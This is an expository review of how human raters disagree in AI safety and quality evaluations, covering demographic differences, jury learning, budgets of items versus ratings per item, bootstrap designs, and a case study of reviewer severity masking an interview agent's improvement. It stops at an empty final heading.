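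Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against treating disagreement as error in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). As summarised in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), their account is that a rating depends on the rater, the item and the question together, so disagreement can expose an ambiguous item or a badly worded question as well as a bad rater. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes two further contributions. Barbara Plank and colleagues (2014) improved language software by weighting its training examples by how much annotators agreed on them. Valerio Basile and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should use disagreement instead of resolving it, even on objective tasks.

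The error view is strongest when someone could check the answer, as with the galaxy images in Galaxy Zoo. It also suits moderators who apply a written rule, because a moderator who ignores the rule is wrong, even if sincere. The information view is strongest when only people's reactions could settle the question. If 40% of an audience is offended by a joke, for example, the joke is offensive to those people. Many evaluations mix the two. Whether a chatbot's answer is "safe" depends partly on facts, such as whether a dose is dangerous, and partly on what people will tolerate.

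### Group differences as bias

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) treat disagreement as error in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*. They analysed three sets of labels for Wikipedia comments, with about ten crowd workers per comment. They compared each pair of groups using only comments that people from both groups had labelled. The table gives the percentage of labels that called a comment a personal attack, aggressive or toxic.

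| Annotators | Personal attack | Aggressive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16.0 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| Women | 18.7 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Under 30 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| Over 30 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| No bachelor's degree | 17.6 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 15.8 | 17.6 | 12.6 |
| Non-native speakers of English | 14.4 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Native speakers of English | 20.0 | 23.2 | 16.9 |

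Native speakers labelled comments toxic over 40% more often than non-native speakers did. If a company sent one chatbot's answers to native speakers and another's to non-native speakers, the second chatbot could look much safer just because of who rated it.

Liu and colleagues then tested all four characteristics together. Age and language had significant effects in most of the tests, but education had no significant effect in any. The raw gap between people with and without degrees may therefore come from differences in their age or language.

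To correct for such differences, Liu and colleagues built a model called GroupAnno. It works with each annotator's sensitivity, which is the share of truly toxic comments that the annotator flags:

expected sensitivity = overall average + effects of the annotator's groups + individual deviation

Suppose average sensitivity is 70%, with native speakers 6 points higher and people over 30 4 points higher. A new annotator in both groups starts with an expected sensitivity of 80%, before labelling anything. This helps with crowd workers who label only a few items. A similar equation covers specificity, the share of acceptable comments that the annotator leaves alone. An extended EM algorithm alternates between estimating the group effects and the true labels, and trains a classifier for new comments.

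Like the Dawid-Skene procedure, GroupAnno starts from the annotators' votes, and the significance tests treat the majority label as the truth. If seven non-native speakers miss an insult in American slang and three native speakers flag it, the tests count the three as wrong, even though they are right. The labels would be the same if all ten understood the insult but the seven weren't bothered by it, in which case neither group made a mistake.

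### DICES-350: how far groups differ

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) deliberately speak of diversity instead of bias in *DICES Dataset*. For DICES-350, the fully crossed set of chatbot conversations from the first section, they recruited American raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Every rater read the same conversations, so differences between groups of raters can't come from the material.

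The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and the conversation was labeled unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of them. This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. If a rater has a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and these mistakes are independent, the rater will label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. According to the published counts, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The removals may all have been justified, but they changed the make-up of the pool.

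In one conversation, the user suggests looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They plausibly suggest that the history of racist violence in America explains the gap. However, they chose this example from 350 conversations, and with groups this small, a handful would show such a gap by chance.

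In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns across all the conversations. For each group of raters, they divided the agreement among its members by the members' agreement with everyone else, after correcting both figures for chance. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

The study tested whether a ratio could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic labels among the raters while keeping each rater's answers together. If shuffled groups rarely produce a ratio as extreme as the real one, group membership probably matters. Neither age nor gender mattered alone, but some combinations of gender and ethnicity did.

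| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people. The differences are also small compared with the disagreement within each group. White men disagreed with one another 78% as often as expected by chance, and with everyone else 83% as often.

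### Groups and individuals

Homan and colleagues measured differences in strictness instead of agreement. They combined DICES-350 with its larger companion, DICES-990, whose raters came from the United States and India. Their multilevel model estimates a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation, along with the effects of race, gender, age and education.

The table uses the published estimates to compare groups and individuals. It starts with a conversation that a certain White man has a 33% chance of calling unsafe, then changes one thing about the rater at a time. The estimates come from the version of the model without combined effects.

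| Change to the rater | Chance of calling the conversation unsafe |
|---|---|
| Black instead of White | 38% |
| Woman instead of man | 42% |
| South Asian instead of White | 76% |
| Same demographic group, one standard deviation stricter | 68% |
| Same demographic group, one standard deviation more lenient | 9% |

Most group differences are much smaller than the differences between individuals within a group. South Asian raters are the exception, but some of them probably worked in India and the model has no term for country, so the gap may partly be between countries.

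Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics strongly influence ratings, especially in combination. East Asian women reported fewer risks than East Asian men, but among White and South Asian raters, women reported more than men. Comparing all women with all men would partly hide these opposite effects, much as the overall conviction rate hid the effects of women jurors in London.

Groups also differed in how much the severity of harm affected their ratings. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme, while White raters' rose by only 11 percentage points. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the estimate for that group is uncertain.

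### D3code: 21 countries

Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 items for offensiveness on a 5-point scale. The dataset, D3code, contains 4,554 social media comments in English, each rated by at least three people per region.

The researchers took each region's majority vote on each comment. They print three comments on which the regions differed most, including one about transgender athletes. The eight regions split four to four on each. Chance alone could produce these splits, though they look like cultural differences. If a comment divided people evenly in every region, each regional majority would be a coin toss, and the regions would split four to four 27% of the time.

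The same problem affects their finding that comments about social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, caused the most disagreement between regions. The standard deviation of the regional votes averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for randomly chosen ones, but the standard deviation of eight coin tosses would average 0.46. People clearly disagree about these comments, but this measure can't establish that the disagreement is between regions.

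Prabhakaran and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing raters within and across regions. North Americans had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.143 with one another and 0.110 with people elsewhere, a ratio of 1.31 that was significant after correction. Results were similar for Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. In the Sinosphere (the region that includes China), people agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

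Region therefore matters, but even North Americans disagreed with one another 86% as often as chance would predict, compared with 89% for outsiders. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*, a 2018 paper by Joni Salminen and colleagues, reports a similar result.

Moral values divided some raters more sharply than geography did. Davani and colleagues sorted people into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about values such as loyalty and equality. One cluster had a ratio of internal to external agreement of 1.46, higher than any region's. Another had a ratio of 0.75, meaning its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. An evaluator who recruits equal numbers from each region could still get a pool that leans toward one set of values.

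Data cleaning can also change whose opinions count. Raters could say they did not understand a comment, and the main analysis excluded those answers. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa.

### What a shared pool can settle

When the same raters judge two systems, their severity affects both systems equally, but their tastes can still favor one. The result therefore holds for people like those raters. Suppose 90% of people in pool X accept jokes about religion, and 20% in pool Y do. If chatbot A tells such jokes and chatbot B declines to, A will probably win in pool X and B in pool Y, however many raters each pool contains.

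The evaluator won't see this problem in the agreement rates. Two people from pool X agree about such a joke 82% of the time, and two from pool Y agree 68% of the time. In a pool drawn equally from both, two people agree only about 50% of the time. An evaluator who picked the pool with the highest agreement would choose X and exclude pool Y, where most people object.

Which group of raters agrees most also depends on how agreement is measured. In DICES-350, White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. On Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for lopsided answers, Latino raters agreed most and White raters were near the bottom.

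DICES-350 also contains a real case of two pools with different standards. Google's in-house safety experts labelled the same conversations as the crowd and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were stricter on 30% and more lenient on 4%. As with judges and juries, this imbalance suggests a difference in severity. On the error view, the crowd missed the harm in about 105 conversations. But the experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may be applying the company's policy more strictly than the public would.

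### A jury of predicted raters

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues propose that developers openly choose whose opinions count. Ordinary software for detecting toxic comments learns from majority labels, so it reproduces the views of the largest group. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which such software scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 after the analysts accounted for people outside the majority.

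Jury learning replaces the single majority label with a simulated panel:

1. A model learns to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment. It combines software that processes the text with methods from film recommendation systems, which learn individual tastes.
2. A developer or moderator specifies the jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four ethnic groups.
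3. The software draws people from the dataset who fit these seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw many times with the same composition and reports the median of the juries' averages.

If three juries averaged 1.6, 2.1 and 2.3, the reported score would be the median, 2.1. The software can also show how many juries would have decided differently and find the smallest change in jury composition that would reverse the decision.

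Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to decide whether comments were toxic. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

That figure measures how much the jury's composition matters, but it doesn't establish that the new decisions were better. The model's predictions of individual ratings were still far from perfect, with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. A jury with many seats for a small group may also draw the same few people repeatedly. Unlike jurors in court, the people whose ratings are predicted never read the new comment or discuss it.

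The method leaves the central dispute to whoever assigns the jury seats, and more accurate predictions cannot resolve it. One moderator might give extra seats to women and Black people because they are common targets of online abuse, while another might want the jury to match the site's users.

### When voters write the questions

On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, nobody selects the raters. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed systems and vote for one, and their votes determine the ranking.

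A voter's severity cancels out here too, but voters ask their own questions. If programmers mostly ask about code and teachers mostly ask about lessons, a system that wins programmers' votes may be better at code, or programmers may like its style on any subject. As in a nested design, the votes alone can't separate these two explanations.

The mix of voters can also decide the ranking. Suppose programmers prefer system A to system B 65% of the time, and everyone else prefers A only 40% of the time. If half the voters are programmers, A wins 52.5% of the votes. If the share of programmers falls to 30%, A wins 47.5% and drops below B, although neither system has changed. More votes from the same mix would make the ranking more precise but would not remove this effect. To tell whether the groups differ in taste or in the subjects they ask about, the organisers would have to show both groups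 the same prompts and answers.

### Would the difference survive a second attempt?

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design. One way to tell them apart is to bring the same raters back, first with the same instructions and then with clearer ones, because each cause should produce different results.

| Cause of the difference | Same raters, same instructions | Same raters, clearer instructions |
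|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Different readings of the instructions | Remains | Shrinks |
| Different opinions or tastes | Remains | Remains |
| Missing knowledge, such as unfamiliar slang | Remains | Remains |

The shuffling tests on DICES-350 and D3code make slips an unlikely explanation for the significant group differences, because random slips wouldn't vary systematically with demographic group. The tests can't rule out that groups read the instructions differently. D3code could have helped check this, since half of its raters received a definition of "extremely offensive" and the other half used their own, but Davani and colleagues do not compare the two halves in the main text.

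A difference that remains after both steps may not be a difference of opinion, as the last row shows. A rater who doesn't know a slang word will miss the insult every time, even with a better definition of "toxic". Researchers could explain the word and ask again. If the rater then flags the comment, the first answer was an error.

Clearer instructions can also remove disagreement without changing anyone's mind. If the instructions count every joke about religion as offensive, raters will agree more because they are following a rule. Their labels then measure how well an answer complies with the rule, which a company enforcing a policy needs to know, but they no longer measure how many people would take offence.

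## How many raters and how many items: reproducibility studies, 2023 to 2026

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 ratings could buy one rating for each of 1,000 answers, five for each of 200, or 100 for each of 10. With N items and K ratings per item, the total is N × K. Adding items makes the result depend less on which questions are in the test, while adding ratings per item makes it depend less on who rates each answer.

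Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace the usual choice of three to five ratings per item to work such as Snow and colleagues (2008). They point out that this literature dealt with labels for machine learning in general, not evaluation.

### Simulating a comparison

Researchers who wanted to test directly how many raters and items to use would have to repeat one evaluation many times with new items and new raters, which is too expensive. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built a simulator instead, described in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. It represents tasks in which an AI system predicts how people will rate something, such as the toxicity of a comment. The better system is the one whose answers are closer to the people's ratings.

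1. Invent 1,000 items, each with its own average rating and its own amount of disagreement.
2. Draw five human ratings for each item. Draw five answers from system A in the same way, so that A imitates people perfectly.
3. Draw five answers from system B after shifting each item's average up or down by a random amount.
4. Resample these data, and calculate how much closer A is to the human ratings than B is.
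5. Pool A's and B's answers to each item and draw both systems' answers from the pool, so that any remaining gap is due to chance.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times. The p-value is the share of cases in which a chance gap exceeds a gap between the real systems.

Because the data were simulated, Wein and colleagues could also generate fresh test sets and calculate the true p-value. They tested how closely six ways of resampling a single test set matched it. When B differed only slightly from A, resampling items but using only the first response to each was off by 0.063, even with the most favorable measure of performance. That error is larger than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Resampling items and keeping all five responses missed the true value by 0.002.

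The software became the Variance Estimation Toolkit, which later studies extended. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted it to real datasets and varied the number of items (N) and raters per item (K). With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean answer and the mean human rating.

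Another measure, called Wins, counts the items on which A is closer to people than B is. In the simulations, extra items improved it more than extra ratings did. Suppose A's error on an item is 0.10 in one simulation and 0.11 in the next, while B's is 0.12 both times. The mean absolute error changes, but A wins the item both times, so the extra precision from more ratings would not change Wins.

### Forest vs Tree

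*Forest vs Tree* extended the method to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. They fitted the simulator to the toxicity comments, DICES-350, D3code and two sets of labels for tweets about jobs.

Two of the measures led to very different recommendations. Accuracy checks whether a system's most common answer matches the most common human label. Total variation adds up the differences between the human and system percentages for each label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a system does so 90% of the time, accuracy treats this as a perfect match, but total variation is 0.6, with 0.3 from "toxic" and 0.3 from "not toxic".

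The table shows the smallest budget that produced a significant difference and the split of that budget that gave the lowest p-value. The number of items is the budget divided by K, rounded down.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings (2,500 items × 1) | 1,000 ratings (8 items × 120) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 ratings (1,000 items × 1) | 500 ratings (6 items × 80) |
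| D3code | 2,500 ratings (1,250 items × 2) | 1,000 ratings (7 items × 140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 ratings (250 items × 1) | 250 ratings (6 items × 40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 ratings (5 items × 100) | 250 ratings (1 item × 240) |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that one to five ratings per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The results for total variation support this. For accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five cases, so they recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority.

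Eight comments are enough in the simulation because system B is distorted to the same degree on every comment. The right-hand column is unsuitable as a design for a real test, because a developer who tries a toxicity filter on eight comments learns almost nothing about how it handles slang or sarcasm.

Another problem is that the simulator fitted to question 3 of the job tweets makes the tweets almost identical. Its published settings imply that the most popular answer gets about 27% of the responses on nearly every tweet, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so one tweet is as informative as any other. The researchers checked the fit by comparing the overall share of each answer, which can't show whether the real tweets vary more.

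The advantage of a high K also depends on how one measures it. *Forest vs Tree* reports how often the better system came out ahead in simulations of the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings:

| Comments × ratings | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 25 × 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

Single ratings were clearly best for accuracy. The low figures at the bottom probably include many ties, since two systems can easily match the majority equally often on ten comments. For total variation, the two extremes were about equally good, and the usual five ratings were worse than either. With 1,000 ratings of toxicity, the p-value was lowest at 120 ratings per comment, but the confidence interval was narrowest at five.

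### Three ways to resample raters

These simulators treat ratings of different items as independent. Homan and colleagues say this is valid when, for example, the pool is large and each person rates at most one item. In most studies, though, each person rates many items, so Pandita and colleagues used real ratings linked to individual raters in their May 2026 study. They compared three versions of the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing at random from its data with replacement, so the same item or rater can be drawn more than once.

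The first resamples the whole grid, and suits fully crossed data such as DICES-350:

1. Draw N items.
2. Draw K raters once for the whole study.
3. Take these raters' ratings of all the drawn items.

The second resamples raters within each item:

1. Draw N items.
2. For each item separately, draw K raters from the people who rated it.

The third resamples batches, and suits the toxicity data, with its batches of 20 comments:

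1. Draw enough batches to supply N items.
2. Draw items within each batch.
3. Draw K raters for each batch and take their ratings of all its drawn items.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, and one always gives 3 and the other always gives 4. If we resample the grid with K = 2, we draw the rater who gives 4 twice a quarter of the time, so the average is 4. It is 3 a quarter of the time and 3.5 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35. If we instead draw two raters separately for each answer, the 3s and 4s nearly balance over 200 draws, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.035. Resampling within items therefore makes the average look ten times as precise, although the ratings come from the same two people.

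*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) had already shown that the grid method gives reasonable estimates of variance even when many cells of the grid are empty. If the method draws an item three times and a rater twice, that rater's score for the item counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates. No bootstrap is exact for such data. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the grid method usually overstates the variance of an average slightly. Its p-values may therefore be somewhat too high.

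### How much the shared raters cost

Pandita and colleagues again compared two simulated systems, a perfect system A and a worse system B. A's answers were human ratings of the same items from a new draw of raters. B's were produced the same way, but the researchers changed a fraction of them at random. In the table, "tracked" means the grid method for DICES-350 and the batch method for toxicity, and "not tracked" means resampling within items. Each cell gives the smallest budget that reached significance.

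| Data and measure | Share of B's answers changed | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES-350, mean absolute error | 30% | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| DICES-350, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES-350, F1 score | 20% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
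| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The data and the systems are the same within each row, so the left-hand p-values and budgets look better only because their calculation counts repeated judgments by one person as independent evidence. In the first row, the best design had 40 ratings per conversation. Under the grid method, the same 40 draws of a rater cover every conversation in the study. The tests never went above K = 100, so once K reached that limit, a larger budget could add conversations but not raters. This helps explain why even 50,000 ratings were not enough in the third row.

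For toxicity, the best design for accuracy had one rating per comment. When the batch method draws 500 comments in batches of 20, it draws one rater for each of the 25 batches, so the 500 labels come from 25 draws of a rater. A budget of 2,500 gives 125 draws. If the increase in the budget needed were exactly fivefold and due entirely to shared raters, the design effect formula from the first section would put the correlation within a batch at about 0.21.

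The researchers tested only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Accuracy required more than 250 and at most 500 ratings without tracking, and more than 1,000 and at most 2,500 with tracking.

The batch method also adds variance unrelated to raters. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 yields about 13 different ones on average, and each repeated comment has the same labels every time. This alone nearly doubles the variance due to items. It could explain the whole increase in the budget for mean absolute error, but probably not the whole increase for accuracy.

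The artificial systems further limit the results. Systems A and B each get their own draw of raters, as in a nested design, so the penalty should be smaller when the same people grade both. Real systems also don't make errors at random. A system that fails mainly on one dialect needs a test with enough comments in that dialect, and these budgets don't account for that.

The toxicity comments have only five real raters each, so a simulated K of 20 reuses the same five people. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity, which suggests that the small number of raters affects the pattern. The total number of ratings required also varies between simulators. When raters weren't tracked, accuracy on toxicity needed 500 ratings in this study and 2,500 in *Forest vs Tree*, with the distortion set to 30% in both. Evaluators can't treat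 1,000 ratings, or any other number in these tables, as a general rule.

### One rating on twice as many documents

Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset builders seriously consider having more people rate each item. Riley and colleagues give the opposite advice for ranking translation systems. In their simulations for both language pairs, one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

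Riley and colleagues had only three ratings of each translation. Two simulated studies of the same documents would therefore share twice as many identical ratings if each collected two per document instead of one, which would make double rating look more stable than it is. To keep the comparison fair, they drew new documents for every study. A study with half as many documents is half as likely to share one with another study, which exactly offsets the doubled chance of sharing a rating.

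Both designs also used same-rater grouping. Riley and colleagues could not test ten or more ratings per item, and they warn that other tasks may have different patterns of noise.

### Items, ratings and raters in one formula

Much of the conflict disappears once the number of ratings per item is separated from the number of people. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems by their average scores, and everyone who receives a question grades both systems' answers to it. The variance of the measured gap is roughly

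variance = V_item / N + V_residual / (N × K) + V_rater / R

V_item is how much the true gap between the systems varies from question to question. V_rater is how much raters differ in their overall preference for one system. V_residual covers noise and each rater's reactions to particular answers. R is the number of distinct raters, who share the work equally. If each system had its own raters, V_rater would be larger because it would also include differences in how harshly raters score.

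For a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so the middle term doesn't change. Raising K reduces N, which increases the first term. The last term depends only on how many people take part. Here are the standard errors for 1,000 paired gradings, with V_item and V_residual set at 1 and V_rater at 0.1:

| Questions × ratings | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
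| 100 × 10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

One rating per question is best in both columns, as Riley and colleagues found. Their two designs drew on the same pool of six or seven raters, so the last term was similar in both. Hiring more raters also helps. With one rating per question, going from 10 raters to 100 halves the standard error without increasing the total number of ratings.

In a fully crossed design, where everyone grades everything, R equals K, so a study can add people only by collecting more ratings per question. With the same variances, the best choice is K = 10, which gives a standard error of 0.14. Pandita and colleagues' grid method has this structure, so it can make a high K look necessary when the study needs more people instead. An evaluator who only wants to rank systems could give 100 people ten different questions each and get a standard error of 0.05 with the same budget.

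The first term is the reason to use the same questions for both systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns that when systems answer different questions, differences in difficulty get mixed up with differences in quality. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar division for randomness in a model's own answers. Averaging repeated answers to a question reduces that randomness but leaves the variation between questions, whereas a paired comparison can greatly reduce the latter if the two models find the same questions hard. It adds that the total variance is what matters in an experiment, and that one score per question is enough to estimate it. (With one rating per item, the evaluator can't separate V_item from V_residual, but their sum is enough for these two terms of the standard error.)

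So far, a new item has cost nothing except its ratings. When items are expensive, a second opinion can be the better buy. If preparing an item costs c times as much as one rating, the sum of the first two terms is smallest for a given budget at

K = √(c × V_residual / V_item)

If paying an expert to write a task costs as much as nine ratings and the two variances are equal, the best K is 3. For comments that already exist in large numbers, c is close to zero, so one rating per comment is enough.

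### When the aim is the range of opinion

The formula applies to averages, but some evaluators want to know how people divide on each item. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic, the share of K independent raters who do so has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / K). This error is 22 percentage points with five raters, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100, and rating other comments doesn't reduce it.

Translation research has also found that scoring individual items requires repeated ratings. Riley and colleagues cite 2015 work by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which used crowd workers' scores and concluded that at least 15 ratings per item were necessary for a good correlation with the true scores. One rating per item can still be enough to rank systems, because errors on single translations largely cancel in a system's average.

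The Google simulations mostly test how well a system reproduces human ratings item by item. In Wein and colleagues' simulator, system B's scores are too high on some items and too low on others, so its average is about right. An evaluator who ranked the systems by average score would find little wrong with B, no matter how many items the test contained.

Single ratings can even favor the wrong system. For example, an evaluator might use many comments that 40% of people would call "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". System A reproduces this split by answering "toxic" at random 40% of the time, while system B always answers "not toxic". A matches a randomly chosen person's label 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of the time, and B matches it 60% of the time. B looks better although it ignores the minority, and adding comments makes that result more certain. With a hundred human ratings and a hundred answers from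 each system per comment, the evaluator would see that only A's percentages are close to the human ones. *Forest vs Tree* could not reveal this problem because its own system B errs at random instead of exaggerating the majority.

If the systems state probabilities, the evaluator can compare them without collecting more ratings per comment. The evaluator scores each system by the squared difference between its probability and a single human label, counting "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. If 40% of raters would call each comment toxic, system A, which says 40%, has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. System B, which says 0%, has an average of 0.40, so A correctly ranks higher with one rating per comment. *Forest vs Tree* lists systems that give such "soft labels" among the cases its simulator doesn't cover, so its advice to collect many ratings may not apply to them.

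## When the graders change: severity and drift in AI evaluations, 2026

The calculations in the last section describe a one-time evaluation. A company that scores the same AI system for months also has to deal with reviewers who join, leave or change their standards. If a strict reviewer joins while the system is improving, the average score may not change. Zhang and Esposito found this at micro1, a Silicon Valley company whose AI agent interviews job candidates by voice and video.

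### Fourteen batches and three reviewers

Between late March and late August 2026, micro1's reviewers watched recordings of real interviews and filled in a checklist covering nine areas, including latency (delays before the agent responds), conversation structure and audio quality. An interview's score in each area is the share of that area's checks it passed, and the main index is the average of the nine scores. Reviewers could also flag a critical failure, and they rated their overall impression of each interview from 1 to 10.

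The data cover 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, one to two weeks apart. Reviewer A worked on every batch, so the design is connected. Reviewer B joined with the batch of 21 May and scored 976 interviews, about half of the total from then on. Reviewer C worked on only one batch.

Zhang and Esposito express the index in standard deviations, calculated across 3,521 recordings, including interviews by test versions of the agent.

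### Separating the batch from the reviewer

Zhang and Esposito fitted their score equation from the first section as a regression, with one effect for each batch and one for each reviewer, and set A's effect to zero. Each batch effect is then the expected average score if A had scored the whole batch. B's effect, estimated from the nine batches that both reviewers worked on, was −0.79 standard deviations. The agent was in the same state for both reviewers in any given fortnight, so a steady gap between their scores points to a difference between the reviewers.

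Batch effects alone explained 1.4% of the variance in the index. Adding reviewer effects raised this to 16.2%, so knowing who scored an interview helps predict its score much more than knowing when the interview took place.

The 1.4% understates how much the agent changed, because B's lower scores partly offset the agent's improvement over the same period. After adjustment for reviewers, the batch effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, equivalent to about 5% of the variance. The reviewers' share of the variance is specific to this pair. Among the HealthBench physicians, severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in grades.

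### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

With two reviewers, the raw average of a batch is

raw average = adjusted batch effect + share of interviews scored by B × B's effect

On 9 May, B had not started, so the last term was zero. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 interviews (43%), so the last term was 0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34.

| Change from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
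|---|---|
| Adjusted batch effect | +0.48 |
| Change of reviewers | −0.34 |
| Raw average | +0.13 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Nearly three-quarters of the measured improvement disappears from the raw average.

Over the whole period, the raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102, with a standard error of 0.021. A manager who saw only the raw averages would have concluded that months of engineering work had produced no improvement.

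The batch effects still contain sampling error, so Zhang and Esposito also smoothed them. They assumed that the agent's true level moves by a random amount between batches, and estimated the typical size of these moves from the data. The smaller the moves, the more a batch's smoothed value depends on neighbouring batches rather than on its own estimate. The smoothed index rose from 0.05 on 29 March to 0.58 on 10 August.

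The clearest gain was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews that failed at least one check fell from 63% to 23%. Problems with keeping sound and picture in sync fell from 16% to almost none, though this result is less certain after correcting for testing nine areas. Four areas and the reviewers' overall impression showed no statistically significant change. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May before falling to 2.5% in August.

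An index can hide such opposite movements. Around a software release on 12 April, the adjusted index rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Each figure compares only two batches before the release with two after it, so neither proves that the release caused the change.

### Why one leniency correction fails

It would be simpler to add 0.79 to all of B's scores. But B was not equally strict about everything.

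| Measure | B compared with A, same batches |
|---|---|
| Latency | 1.40 standard deviations lower |
| Main index | 0.79 standard deviations lower |
| Conversation structure | 0.13 standard deviations lower |
| Overall impression | 0.09 standard deviations higher (not significant) |
| Critical failures flagged | 2.2 percentage points fewer |

Adding 0.79 to B's latency scores would leave them 0.61 too low on A's scale, and adding it to B's structure scores would make them 0.66 too high. Since B scored 43% of the August batch and none of the 9 May batch, conversation structure would seem to improve by 0.28 standard deviations between the two dates, and latency would seem to get worse by 0.26, even if the agent had not changed.

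The two reviewers largely agreed on whether the video froze, whether sound and picture matched, and how the agent handled interruptions. They disagreed about latency, the pace of speech, and audio quality, where the checks require more judgment. Interviews lost points most often for latency, so the disagreement over latency probably accounts for much of the gap in the index.

B was the stricter reviewer on the checklist but the more lenient one on critical failures, so the change of reviewers had the opposite effect on the critical failure rate. The raw rate fell significantly, by 1.16 percentage points a month. After the adjustment, it fell by 0.78 points a month, which was no longer significant.

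Even that adjustment may be wrong, because the reviewers' difference over critical failures did not last. In three of the first four batches they shared, B's rate was between 5.5 and 7.2 points below A's. From 13 July, the two rates were never more than 0.6 points apart. The reviewers may have come to agree on what counts as critical, or such failures may have become too rare for a difference to show. Either way, applying the average gap of 2.2 points to the batch of 10 August adds almost a point to its failure rate, although B flagged slightly more failures than A in that batch.

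### Did the agent really improve?

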